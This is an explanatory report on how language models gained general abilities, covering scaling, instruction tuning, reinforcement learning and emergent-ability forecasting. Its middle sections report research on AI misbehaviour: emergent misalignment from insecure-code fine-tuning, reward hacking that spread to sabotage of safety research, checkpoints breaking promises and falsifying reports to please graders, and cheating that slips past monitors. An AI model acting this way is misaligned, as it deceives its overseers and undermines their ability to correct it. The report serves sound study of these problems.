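In March 2019, OpenAI set up a company that could take investors' money. In *The OpenAI Mission*, Brockman and Sutskever explained that it would raise more capital for building safe AGI, which they expected to be useful for a wide variety of tasks, as computers are. In a draft of the announcement, OpenAI expected to need "many billions of dollars" and named reinforcement learning, robotics and language as the areas where its existing plan had produced breakthroughs. So language had become one of three routes, but not yet the main one. There is little doubt that, from GPT-3 in 2020 onward, OpenAI was scaling language models to make them more general.

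Hao (2020), in *The Messy, Secretive Reality behind OpenAI’s Bid to Save the World*, reported that OpenAI's staff voted every year on when AGI would arrive, and that half of them expected it within 15 years. Hao also described a divided field, in which some people thought the necessary techniques already existed and only had to be scaled up and combined, while others thought deep learning would never be enough. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who had moved to Tesla, took a version of the first position in an email to Musk in January 2018. He strongly suspected that computing power was necessary for AGI and "possibly even sufficient", since the core algorithms had hardly changed since the 1990s. His forecast was about computing power and didn't single out language.

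### Who expected prediction to lead to generality?

The idea that predicting text well requires intelligence is older than OpenAI. In 1999, the computer scientist Matt Mahoney argued that a program with a perfect model of human conversation could pass the Turing test. If it knows the probability of every possible dialogue, it can work out how likely a person would be to give each answer to a question:

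$$p(\text{answer} \mid \text{question}) = \frac{p(\text{question followed by answer})}{p(\text{question})}$$

A program that can predict how likely a person is to give each answer can choose its answers with those probabilities, and a judge who sees only the text couldn't tell it from a person. Better prediction also lets a program compress text into shorter files, so Mahoney proposed text compression as a measurable alternative to the Turing test.

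Hutter also linked prediction to general ability. His theoretical ideal agent, AIXI, predicts what it will observe and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. In 2006, he launched a prize for compressing 100 megabytes of Wikipedia, reasoning that compressing well is closely related to acting intelligently. The rules count the size of the decompression program as well as the compressed file, so a large language model would fail badly. Hutter and Mahoney were right about the link between prediction and general ability, but neither showed that gradient descent on a large part of the web would produce a good enough predictor for the link to matter. Hutter and Legg also treated prediction as only one part of an intelligent agent, which had to choose its actions as well.

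Others expected general ability to come from many systems instead of one. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler argued that AI research was producing a growing collection of services, each built for a bounded task, and that together these could do anything people wanted without a single general agent. He allowed that a narrow service such as translation might need broad knowledge of the world, and this has held up well. His picture of separate services has held up less well, since developers now get a translator, a programmer and a tutor from the same set of weights. His distinction between wide abilities and agency still matters, because a system can have wide abilities without being an agent with its own goals.

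Richard Ngo's *AGI Safety from First Principles* (2020) came closer to describing what happened. It contrasted a task-based approach, in which developers train a system on each task they want it to do, with a generalization-based approach, in which a system trained on some tasks can do new ones with little or no further training. Ngo gave GPT-2 and GPT-3 as examples of the second. He expected the task-based approach to work where training data is plentiful, but thought a job such as running a company would need generalization, because nobody can collect enough examples of the whole job.

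The pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen made the most direct case for scaling in *The Scaling Hypothesis* in 2020. Gwern argued that once a model has learned the common patterns in text, it can predict text better only by learning facts, keeping track of a story, or reasoning. Gwern therefore expected larger models trained on varied data to become more general, and thought OpenAI was almost alone among the big laboratories in acting on this.

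Ngo and Gwern deserve credit for seeing what GPT-3 implied when many specialists dismissed it, but both wrote after its results came out. The forecasts of generality from next-token prediction that predate any model showing it are Mahoney's and Hutter's arguments about ideal predictors and the sentiment neuron team's guess about features. Neither would have led a reader in 2017 to expect a model that could learn a new word puzzle from a prompt.

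Several researchers expected language modeling to stay limited. In 2020, Gary Marcus argued that GPT-2's fluency hid a lack of understanding. In *Climbing towards NLU*, published the same year, Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued that a system trained only on the form of language can't learn meaning, because nothing in its training connects words to the world. They imagined a clever octopus that listens in on messages between two people on separate islands. It could learn to imitate their small talk, but couldn't help if one of them was attacked by a bear and asked how to make a weapon from sticks. They also reported that GPT-2 couldn't dependably complete simple sums, though GPT-3 got most three-digit additions right the same year.

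The dispute over whether such models grasp meaning is partly about how to define "meaning". As practical forecasts, though, these arguments did poorly, because models learned more from text about arithmetic and physical objects such as sticks than the arguments implied. Sutskever and Drexler also expected generality to come from somewhere other than a model trained on text, so people who doubted AI weren't the only ones surprised in 2019 and 2020.

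### A lucky find or a chosen means?

On one reading, researchers found generality by accident while pursuing more modest goals. This fits Radford's early work quite well, since he was looking for reusable features and for any practical use of a language model. Even the first tests of GPT-1 without fine-tuning were meant to explain why pretraining helped.

The other reading is that people who wanted to build general intelligence chose next-token prediction as a way to do it. This fits GPT-3 and most of the GPT-2 paper. It also fits the people who paid for the research. Radford worked at a company founded to build general AI, and its research director co-wrote the sentiment paper and encouraged him to extend the work to conversation and questions on many subjects. But this reading doesn't fit 2017, when the same director was telling Musk that the path to AGI ran through self-play.

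OpenAI intended to build broadly capable AI, though which of its projects succeeded was partly luck. It tried several approaches, including a failed Reddit model and years of robotics work, and one of its smaller projects succeeded. Brockman told Levy that the strategy was to push hard on problems and have faith that someone in the field would find the missing ingredient. Because the company tried so many things, its eventual success is weak evidence that anyone there knew which would work.

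So generality was intended throughout, but for about two years, ending with GPT-2 at the latest, the people training OpenAI's language models had a more limited goal. Even after they began aiming for a general system, its abilities still surprised them, because they couldn't predict which tasks the next model would be able to do.

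## Post-training: breadth sought on purpose and side effects nobody sought

GPT-3 could do many tasks, but people had to write each one as the start of a document for it to continue. When asked to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, it might reply with more requests of the same kind, because web pages contain lists of such requests. From 2021, developers trained models to treat requests as instructions, and later to solve problems with checkable answers. Breadth was now a stated aim of training. The same training also changed models' behavior in ways nobody had asked for, including the circumstances in which they keep a promise.

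### Learning to follow instructions

Instruction tuning means fine-tuning a model on many tasks at once, each written as a request followed by a good response. It uses the ordinary next-token loss, usually counted only on the response. In 2021, Google researchers built FLAN by rewriting more than 60 existing datasets as instructions and fine-tuning a model with 137 billion weights on them. To see whether it had learned to follow instructions in general, they tested it on types of task left out of the fine-tuning. Without examples in the prompt, FLAN beat GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets. T0, built by another group the same year, often beat GPT-3 with about a sixteenth as many weights.

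This was close to the hand-made multitask collection that GPT-2's developers had thought too laborious to build. But it worked only on pretrained models that were large enough. In FLAN's experiments, the same fine-tuning made models with 8 billion weights or fewer worse at types of task they hadn't been fine-tuned on. A few dozen datasets can't give a model most of the knowledge it needs to answer questions on any subject, but they can train it to respond to a question with an answer, which matters a great deal if it already has the knowledge. PaLM's trouble writing in the right language was a problem of this sort, in which a model has the ability but doesn't respond as asked.

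Preference training deals with requests that have no single correct response. People compare pairs of answers, and a separate network, the reward model, learns to give each answer a score r. It usually treats the probability that people prefer answer A to answer B as

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

so an answer that scores one point higher should win about 73% of comparisons. Reinforcement learning then makes high-scoring answers more likely. When OpenAI applied this to GPT-3 in 2022, its human raters preferred the answers of a version with 1.3 billion weights to those of the original with 175 billion. The small model hadn't overtaken the large one in knowledge, but it was much better at giving people what they had asked for. The tuned models also followed some instructions about code and in languages other than English, although both were rare in the fine-tuning data.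 So even training that aimed at breadth produced more of it than the examples covered.

### Why reinforcement learning needs a model that sometimes succeeds

With mathematics or code, a program can do the grading. The model makes a group of attempts at one problem, typically 16 to 64 according to *From Base Model to Frontier Reasoner*, a university lecture, and each attempt earns a reward of 1 if it is correct and 0 if not. In GRPO, a widely used method, the update depends on how an attempt compares with the rest of its group:

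$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

Here μ is the group's average reward and σ its standard deviation. If 4 of 16 attempts are correct, each correct one gets a value of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training makes the tokens of the correct attempts more likely and those of the wrong ones less likely.

If all 16 attempts fail, their scores all equal the average and the model learns nothing from that problem. A model that succeeds once in 50 tries has a 28% chance of at least one success in a group of 16, while one that succeeds once in 1,000 tries has a 1.6% chance. Reinforcement learning therefore depends on pretraining and instruction tuning to make success common enough to reinforce.

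Some researchers conclude that reinforcement learning mostly brings out abilities a model already has. In 2025, Yue and colleagues gave models many attempts at each problem. Models trained with reinforcement learning did better on a single attempt, but their starting models solved more problems when given a large number of attempts. This would be expected if training concentrates probability on solutions the model could already find and loses some rarer ones. The changes to the weights also look simple. *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that keeping only the top 1% of the update recovered the gains in reasoning. *Some Interesting Papers on RLVR*, a blog post that surveys this work, takes the view that such training changes a model's propensities. However, a simple update could still have large effects, so its simplicity is weak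 evidence about what the model gained.

In *Spurious Rewards* (2025), Shao, Li and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with correct rewards and raised its score on a standard set of mathematics problems by 29.1 points. Random rewards still raised the score by 21.4 points. A random reward carries no information about mathematics, so the training must have strengthened habits the model already had, such as working through a problem in code. Random rewards didn't work on Llama or OLMo models, so there is good reason not to generalize from experiments on Qwen alone.

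Longer training can apparently do more. In 2025, Nvidia researchers trained a model with 1.5 billion weights for an unusually long time on mathematics, code, science, logic puzzles and instructions. On some tasks, the starting model failed however many attempts it got, while the trained one succeeded every time. This seems to conflict with the arithmetic above, since training can't reinforce a success that never happens. But a model can succeed at easier problems and combine what it learns, as Michaud and colleagues' networks did when practice with small groups of bits let them compute the parity of all 16. Both accounts are probably right, for different amounts and mixtures of training.

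### Does practice in mathematics help with anything else?

If reinforcement learning on mathematics made a model better at planning or law, developers could get breadth from a few subjects that are easy to grade. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025), Huan, Li and colleagues compared more than 20 open models tuned for reasoning. Most that did well in mathematics had gained little in other domains. Because the models differed in many ways, the researchers also ran a controlled experiment in which they tuned Qwen3-14B on mathematics alone by different methods. The gains from reinforcement learning carried over to other domains, but supervised fine-tuning on written solutions often made the model lose general abilities.

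One likely reason for the difference is that reinforcement learning trains the model on its own attempts, which changes its habits less than training it to copy someone else's solutions.

Cheng and colleagues found in 2025 that the benefit depends on the subject. They assembled 92,000 problems in mathematics, code, science, logic, simulation and tables, then trained models on one domain and tested them on the others. Performance in mathematics, code and science improved readily with training in other domains, while performance in logic, simulation and tables improved substantially only with training in the same domain. The researchers note that pretraining text contains far more mathematics, code and science than the other three. This supports a modest version of transfer, in which practice at reasoning helps a model use knowledge from pretraining but doesn't replace that knowledge.

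The mathematical results of 2026 don't settle the matter. When GPT-6 Astra helped prove the new result on gaps between primes, nobody had an answer it could recite, so it must have generalized from known mathematics to new mathematics. But that transfer was within a subject that is well suited to checkable rewards and that laboratories train on heavily. OpenAI credits pretraining and reinforcement learning together in its account of Astra, so we can't tell from it whether training outside mathematics contributed.

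Google DeepMind gave more detail about an earlier case. It said that the Gemini model that reached gold-medal standard at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad had trained on theorem-proving data and received a curated collection of solutions, along with general hints about such problems. OpenAI credited its own gold-medal result that year to general-purpose reinforcement learning, without methods specific to the contest. The term "general-purpose model" describes what a system can do, so it can apply to a system that had a great deal of targeted practice. Astra scored nearly perfectly on the hardest FrontierMath problems and much lower on AutomationBench. This looks more like the result of targeted training than of skills transferring evenly across tasks, though the gap may only reflect a difference in difficulty between the two tests.

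### Insecure code and emergent misalignment

Narrow training can also have unexpected effects on a model's behavior in unrelated areas. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which the assistant answers a request for code with code that has an undisclosed security flaw. The examples contained no discussion of ethics or AI. The researchers then asked the model open questions on other subjects, such as what it would do with one wish or as ruler of the world. On eight selected questions, it gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, including claims that AI should enslave people, while the original GPT-4o gave none. On a larger set of questions fixed in advance, the fine-tuned model's rate was about 6%.

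Fine-tuning on secure code, as a control, didn't have this effect, so training on code alone doesn't explain it. Fine-tuning on the same insecure code didn't have it either when the user had a legitimate reason to request it, such as a security class. The flawed programs were identical, so the difference must come from what each dataset implies about the assistant, which helps a teacher in one and harms an unsuspecting user in the other. A third comparison used a model fine-tuned to comply with harmful requests. It complied much more often than the insecure-code model but was far less likely to volunteer malicious views, so emergent misalignment is different from losing the habit of refusing.

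One explanation is that pretraining has already taught the model to represent many kinds of writer, including malicious ones, because it has to predict their text. Training on a dataset of covert sabotage then makes a malicious character more probable in every conversation, much as a few word pairs in a prompt make "opposites" a more probable task. In 2025, OpenAI researchers found support for this when they identified a "toxic persona" feature whose strength largely controlled the effect. Training on a few hundred harmless examples was enough to restore good behavior.

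*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) adds evidence about why some questions draw worse answers than others. A model's activations on a question before the narrow training partly predicted how aligned its answers to that question were afterwards. The training also shifted activations in similar directions on the training prompts and on the unrelated test questions. Both results fit the idea that fine-tuning acts on structure the model already had. The researchers then tried different learning schedules, looking for a solution that fitted the narrow data equally well without the broad damage, but didn't find a convincing one.

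Emergent misalignment is therefore a kind of transfer, and it was a byproduct in all three senses. Before publishing, Betley's group surveyed other researchers, who rated the results highly surprising.

Insecure code is an artificial case, because no developer wants it, but reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing the task as intended, comes up in ordinary training. In *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training*, models trained on four simple games with loopholes in their rules or grading often learned to exploit the loopholes without being told to. MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic had found in 2025 that learning to cheat on coding tasks could lead to broader misalignment, including attempts to sabotage safety research. A flawed grader can evidently cause broad misalignment, as Betley and colleagues' dataset did.

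### Training a model to please its grader

If a grader rewards exactly what the developers want, a model that aims to satisfy the grader will behave the same as one that aims to do what the developers want. Training then can't favor one over the other. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026), a study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, distinguishes the two by changing what a model believes the grader rewards and checking whether its behavior changes. The researchers call a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behavior depends on that belief.

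The researchers fine-tuned models on thousands of invented documents, such as memos, news articles and training manuals, that treat the grader's preference as a fact but never show an AI acting on it. Stating the preference in the prompt wouldn't work well, because a capable model may recognize a test and do what it thinks the testers want to see. In most tests, the preferences were trivial matters of Python style, such as single or double quotation marks.

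An early version of the method failed in an instructive way. The researchers had trained a model to please OpenAI's leadership and then gave it documents in which European law prescribed a certain style. The model adopted the style, reasoning that the leadership must approve of European law. A model that learns what its grader likes might similarly infer that users like it too. Højmark and colleagues therefore used documents that set two parties against each other. One copy of the model learns that the grader wants style f and users want the opposite, and another copy learns the reverse. If R is the rate at which a copy uses style f, the gap is

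$$\Delta_f = \text{logit}\,R(\text{grader wants } f) - \text{logit}\,R(\text{users want } f), \qquad \text{logit}(p) = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

A positive gap means that the model sides with the grader.

To check the method, the researchers trained three versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b, one to please graders, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. The gaps mostly matched the party each version was trained to please. But the version trained to please users slightly favored graders in three of four tests, which the researchers attribute partly to the original model's tendency to favor graders. This is a reason to trust comparisons between versions of one model more than any single measurement.

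For their main result, Højmark and colleagues compared four checkpoints from a training run of OpenAI's o3 that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. They made 36 fine-tuned copies of each checkpoint, covering every pair of four parties (graders, users, OpenAI's leadership and European law), and tested the copies on 14 sets of coding tasks. On average, later checkpoints sided more with the grader against each of the other three parties. Preferences among those three changed comparatively little, so the model hadn't simply become more responsive to authority. The shift toward the grader was clear on short Python exercises and weaker or uncertain on some other tasks.

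Another experiment was about honesty instead of coding style. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and then couldn't finish its task without that tool.

| Rate of broken promises | Grader rewards finishing the task, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished |
|---|---|---|
| Early checkpoint | 40% | 24% |
| Late checkpoint | 87% | 9% |

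On the log-odds scale, the gap grew from about 0.75 to about 4.2. The late checkpoint broke its promise nearly as often before it had seen any of the documents. Documents saying that the grader rewards finishing the task therefore changed little, but documents saying that it rewards honesty made the checkpoint keep its promise. On a test that tempts the model to falsify a report, the late checkpoint's behavior again depended more on what the grader supposedly rewards.

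The documents for this experiment described situations much like the promise test, which may have made the effect larger. Because these checkpoints had no safety training, the rates don't describe the o3 that people used. The comparison does show a change over the course of the run that reading the model's reasoning might have missed. On tests designed to elicit thoughts about graders, the two checkpoints expressed such thoughts in 30% to 32% of transcripts.

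Reward hacking seems to strengthen the tendency. A version of gpt-oss-120b trained to cheat on tests shifted toward the grader's preferred style by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original. For Kimi K2.5, another open model, the shift increased less, from 2 points to 15.

*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) independently repeated the study on a different model, Olmo 3, whose developers published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, and did not find the effect. The replication was a course project, and Olmo's training may have been too short, or put too little pressure on its graders, to produce the effect. Still, it is some evidence that reinforcement learning does not automatically produce reward-seeking.

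Reward-seeking was unspecified and unintended, but unlike emergent misalignment, it didn't come as a surprise. Ajeya Cotra in 2022 and Joe Carlsmith in 2023 had described models that come to care about their reward, well before anyone measured the tendency in o3.

### How a trait spreads without being rewarded

In 1959 the Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev began breeding silver foxes for tameness alone. Within a few generations, the foxes also had floppy ears, curled tails and spotted coats. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (Soubki, Tan and Cranmer, 2026) argues that reinforcement learning changes models in a similar way, and that the same equation describes both processes.

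Give every answer a a score s for some trait, such as 1 if it flatters the user and 0 if it doesn't. The trait level T is the average score over the answers a model gives. A training step makes some answers more likely and others less likely, and ω is the factor by which it multiplies an answer's probability. The change in the trait level is then

$$\Delta T = \text{Cov}(\omega, s) + \mathbb{E}[\omega\,\Delta s]$$

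This is the Price equation, which the geneticist George Price published in 1970. Its last term covers changes in the score of a given answer, which can occur when researchers measure a trait inside the network. A trait of the text itself, such as flattery, gets the same score no matter which model wrote the answer, so only the covariance remains.

Suppose 20% of answers flatter the user. A training step that rewards only correctness multiplies their probability by 1.2 on average and that of the others by 0.95, because the flattering answers happened to be correct more often. The covariance is 0.2 × 1.2 − 0.2, or 0.04, so flattery rises from 20% to 24%. In a simulation with 512 prompts and 16 possible answers to each, Soubki and colleagues included a trait that had no effect on the reward but tended to occur in better answers, and it spread as the equation requires.

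They also trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small language model, on multiple-choice arithmetic with a hint in each prompt. The reward depended only on whether the answer was correct. They varied how often the hints were right and tested whether the model would follow wrong ones. When half the training hints were right, one of three runs ended up following almost every wrong hint. When 75% or 90% were right, two of three did. None did when 10% or 25% were right, or when there were no hints.

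The odds of guessing correctly probably explain this. The example problem has four options, so a model that can't yet do the sums gets 25% by guessing. Following the hint beats guessing only if hints are right more often than that. The model learns the shortcut because it improves the score before the model has learned the arithmetic, and in some runs it never gives the shortcut up. A model trained without hints answered 99% of the test questions correctly, so the task itself wasn't too hard.

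The equation tracked these changes closely. Because it follows from the definitions and can't be false, the experiments mainly show that researchers can estimate its terms from samples. Soubki and colleagues describe it as a way of accounting for changes after each step, and say that it doesn't forecast where training will lead. A forecast needs further assumptions about which strategies a model will try and how quickly each one produces results.

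### Why more varied training may favor reward-seeking

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026), written with researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, examines which training pressures make a trait more or less common. Its framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, quantifies these pressures, and the researchers tested it on language models with several training setups. The blog post *Physics of RL* presents the more specific hypothesis that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge.

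Suppose a model gets 10,000 training updates, split evenly across its environments. Each environment-specific skill gets 1,000 updates if there are 10 environments, but only 10 if there are 1,000. A strategy that works everywhere, such as "work out what the grader checks, then do that", can gain from all 10,000 updates in both cases. It may start out much rarer than the environment-specific skills, but the more environments there are, the less each of those skills can grow before the general strategy overtakes it.

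In the toy model in *Physics of RL*, reward-seeking can win even from a very low starting probability if training is diverse enough. The boundary between where it wins and where it doesn't is roughly a straight line when starting probability and training diversity are both plotted on logarithmic scales. Multiplying the diversity by a fixed factor can therefore offset each tenfold drop in starting probability.

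The same argument applies to arithmetic, careful planning and checking one's own work, which also help in many environments. Raventós and colleagues' regression networks likewise learned a general method only when there were too many tasks to store. So when developers vary training to get broad competence, they may also strengthen reward-seeking. This argument alone isn't enough to predict which general strategy will benefit most, because that depends on how common each one is at the start and how much reward it gets.

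The o3 result is consistent with the hypothesis but doesn't test it, because later checkpoints had also had more training. A direct test would train copies of one model for the same number of steps, some on few environments and others on many, and then measure each copy with contrasting documents. Knowing whether Olmo 3's training was less varied than o3's would also help.

### Attempts to control the side effects

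Soubki and colleagues suggest the obvious remedy of subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever an answer shows the unwanted trait. But the penalty only applies when a monitor detects the trait. A model can learn to cheat in ways the monitor misses, and training reinforces this cheating because it still earns the full reward.

Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It*, get around this by letting the model learn from cheating that a monitor catches, but only in a separate set of weights, which they delete after training. In their experiments this also prevented cheating that the monitor couldn't detect, presumably because caught and uncaught cheating rely on many of the same internal mechanisms. They tested it only on small models with simple monitors.

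Other methods are meant to limit what the model learns from cheating, on the assumption that some will happen. In *inoculation prompting*, the training prompt says that exploiting the grader is acceptable. Cheating then implies less about the model's character, as in the control dataset with the security class. Højmark and colleagues note that this helps only partly and that the model can still generalize badly. Redwood Research's *Fail safe(r) at alignment by channeling reward-hacking into a "spillway" motivation* proposes going further by giving the model a form of reward-seeking designed to be harmless, so that flawed training strengthens that instead of something like a desire for long-term power.

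Spillover can also be useful. OpenAI reported in 2026 that reinforcement learning that rewarded traits such as truthfulness in realistic scenarios improved models' conduct on a range of other tests. Samyani and Jozdien (2026), in *Beneficial Trait RL*, repeated the experiment with their own data. They found the same broad improvement in GPT-OSS-20B, which also better resisted prompts that pushed it to play a harmful character. The effect was much weaker in other models. They suspect that their training data wasn't good enough for those models, or that newer models had less room to improve.

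## Forecasting abilities that were not trained for

Before training begins, developers can usually forecast a model's final loss quite accurately. Its abilities are much harder to forecast, because the same fall in loss can leave one ability unchanged and make another reliable for the first time.

### The scaling law for loss

To find a scaling law, researchers train a series of small models, record their losses and look for a curve that fits them all. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues, who built Chinchilla, used

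$$L(N, D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

N is the number of weights and D the number of training tokens, and the researchers estimate the constants from the data. E is the loss that would remain with an unlimited model and unlimited text, so it is an estimate of the text's entropy. The other two terms are the loss added by having a finite model and finite data. Hoffmann and colleagues put α at about 0.34, which means that each tenfold increase in model size shrinks the model term to about 46% of its previous value. The gains get smaller at a steady rate, so the curve is easy to extend. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) note in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* that such curves span more than seven orders of magnitude.

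OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 says researchers used this method to forecast the model's final loss accurately from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computation. They also forecast how often GPT-4 would solve some of the HumanEval programming exercises, using models trained with at most a thousandth of the computation. Other trends didn't continue. On a task about whether a bet had been worth making, earlier models had done worse as they got larger, but GPT-4 reversed this.

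Task scores are harder to forecast than the overall loss, partly because that loss is an average. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, point out that a model's loss on one answer can differ from its overall loss, especially if the training text contains nothing similar. Tests also tend to score whole answers, which can make smooth progress on single tokens look abrupt.

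### From single tokens to whole answers

Suppose a correct answer is ten tokens long and a grader accepts it only if all ten are right. If the model gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others, it gets the whole answer right with probability p¹⁰.

| Probability of each correct token | Loss per token | Wrong tokens per answer, on average | Fully correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
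| 0.5 | 0.69 | 5 | 0.1% |
| 0.9 | 0.11 | 1 | 35% |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 90% |

The model in the second row makes a fifth as many mistakes as the model in the first and solves about 350 times as many problems. Between the second and third rows, the loss falls by only 0.1, but the model goes from usually failing to usually succeeding.

*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) combines this arithmetic with a scaling law. Suppose the loss on the answer's tokens starts at 0.8 and halves with every tenfold increase in model size. Five models, each ten times larger than the last, would then get 0.03%, 2%, 14%, 37% and 61% of the answers right. The smallest would almost always score zero on a 200-question test. Someone who had tested only the first two models might reasonably conclude that the task was out of reach, even though the loss was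 falling as the law predicts.

Errors aren't independent, since a mistake early in an answer makes later ones more likely. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge this but find that assuming independence still reproduces the shape of many published jumps.

### The dispute over emergent abilities

Wei and colleagues call an ability *emergent* if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. By their definition, nobody could have forecast such an ability by extrapolating the smaller models' scores. GPT-3 models could do almost no three-digit arithmetic until they reached 13 billion weights, and Google's LaMDA models needed 68 billion. On the MMLU exam questions, models with about 10 billion weights or fewer did no better than guessing. These sizes aren't fixed. Du and colleagues note that LLaMA-13B later beat the 175-billion-weight GPT-3 on MMLU because it was trained on more tokens and better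 data.

In one of Wei and colleagues' cases, GPT-3's developers made a forecast and misjudged what more scale would do. After GPT-3 failed at judging whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, the developers (Brown and colleagues) suspected that its architecture or left-to-right training objective was the cause, and suggested training a similarly large model that reads in both directions. But PaLM, which also reads left to right, rose above chance when Google increased its size from 62 billion to 540 billion weights.

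Wei and colleagues also call few-shot abilities unpredictable because pretraining doesn't explicitly include the tasks. They conflate two of the senses of "byproduct", since an ability can be absent from the objective and still improve along a curve that can be extrapolated.

"Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models" had already discussed whether the jumps came from strict scoring, which gives no credit for partly correct answers. On six tasks, the loss on the correct answers improved as small models grew, even though their scores stayed flat. The paper treated strict scoring as at most part of the explanation, because some jumps occurred on classification tasks, where answers can't be partly correct. The falling loss also didn't show at what size the scores would start to rise.

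Schaeffer and colleagues made the stronger claim that emergent abilities may come from the choice of measure. In BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, they found that over 92% of the abilities earlier researchers had labeled emergent appeared under one of two measures. One gives credit only for an exact match with the correct answer, and the other only if the correct option gets the highest probability.

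They then tested GPT-3 models on multiplying two-digit numbers and adding four-digit ones. When they counted wrong digits instead of wrong answers, the models improved smoothly with size. When they went back to marking whole answers right or wrong but used many more test problems, even the smallest models scored above chance. They also produced apparent jumps in ability in image networks, where nobody had reported any, by choosing suitably strict measures.

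Their result for LaMDA is less convincing. The model's jumps on multiple-choice tests disappeared under the *Brier score*, which adds up the squared differences between the model's probabilities and the truth. Lower scores are better. A model that assigns all its probability to one of four options at random gets an average score of 1.5. If it spreads the probability evenly, it gets 0.75, although it is no better at identifying the correct option. A better Brier score can therefore come from reduced overconfidence alone.

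Du and colleagues found this pattern in their models. On MMLU and a similar Chinese test, the Brier score improved early in training, while accuracy and the probability of the correct option stayed at chance until the overall loss fell to about 2.2, when both began to rise. The probability of the correct option is a smooth measure, so strict scoring can't explain why it stayed flat. The question format doesn't seem to explain it either, because scores on a reading test with a similar format improved from the start. Du and colleagues found the same threshold for math word problems in English and Chinese, but they scored those by exact match, which may account for part of the jump.

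Experiments on small networks also show real jumps. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) compares models trained to add numbers that differ only in their random seeds, which set details such as the starting weights. On longer sums, the models fell into two groups, even when measured by the highest loss on any single token, which changes continuously. A developer that trains its largest model only once may at best be able to estimate the probability that the model will acquire such an ability. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) gives another counterexample, a retrieval task that a transformer can't solve at a given difficulty unless it has enough layers.

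The dispute is partly about whether new abilities appear suddenly and whether they can be predicted, which are separate questions. A sudden jump can be quite predictable if theory gives the minimum number of layers needed. The formation of induction heads can be too, since batch size and context length largely determine it. A smooth curve can't help forecasters if nobody has measured it. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) cites Lu and colleagues, who attribute apparent emergence to in-context learning combined with memory and knowledge of language. If they are right, forecasters could track a few basic abilities, but might still not know which tasks a given combination makes possible.

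Schaeffer and colleagues were right about many of the published jumps, and their advice to use finer measures and larger tests improves forecasts. But the survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) and *Understanding AI from the Inside* both conclude that some discontinuities persist under continuous measures. People who use a model for arithmetic need the whole sum to be right, so a jump in the share of fully correct sums is a real change for them, even if accuracy on individual digits improved smoothly.

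### Methods for forecasting task scores

One approach is to forecast a model's loss and then use it to predict what the model can do. Du and colleagues trained more than 30 models with 300 million to 32 billion weights on the same mixture of English and Chinese text and tested them on 12 datasets. Models with the same loss did about equally well, whatever their size and amount of training. On trivia questions, the rank correlation between loss and score was −0.996, where −1 would mean that a lower loss always went with a higher score.

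The correlation was weaker on MMLU, at −0.80, because scores stayed flat until the threshold. This limits the method as an early warning. Du and colleagues trained 28 smaller models on up to 500 billion tokens each, and all scored close to chance on the four tests with a threshold. From those results alone, nobody could have known that a threshold existed or where it was. The figure of 2.2 also applies only to their training text and tokens.

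*Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) cites work by Mayilvahanan and colleagues that extends the main finding. They found that the match between loss and ability held across different architectures and ways of dividing text into tokens, as long as the training data stayed the same. This fits the evidence that breadth depends heavily on the data.

Another method uses fine-tuning to make the jump appear in weaker models. In 2024, Snell and colleagues fine-tuned small models on a task and found that they rose above chance at a higher pretraining loss than models without fine-tuning. By varying the amount of fine-tuning data, they estimated where the jump would occur with none. In some cases, their estimates correctly predicted whether models trained with up to four times as much computation would have the ability. A factor of four is useful for planning the next model, but it is small compared with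 the factor of 10,000 over which OpenAI forecast GPT-4's loss. The forecaster also has to know which task to fine-tune on.

*Observational scaling* uses existing models to predict abilities, without training new ones. Ruan and colleagues (2024) took about 100 public models, summarized their benchmark scores with a few underlying factors, and related these to training computation within each model family. Several supposedly emergent abilities then followed smooth S-shaped curves, and GPT-4's results on agent tasks were predictable from simpler tests. The method relies on the next model having the same mix of strengths as existing ones. If a developer changes the training data or adds a new kind of reinforcement learning, the relation may no longer hold.

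In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) reexamined 46 tasks from an earlier study. They found that a simple transformation of the loss put the scores for only 18 tasks (39%) on a straight line, which would make them easy to extend. On the others, scores fell as models improved, rose and then fell, jumped, varied too much to fit, or showed no trend.

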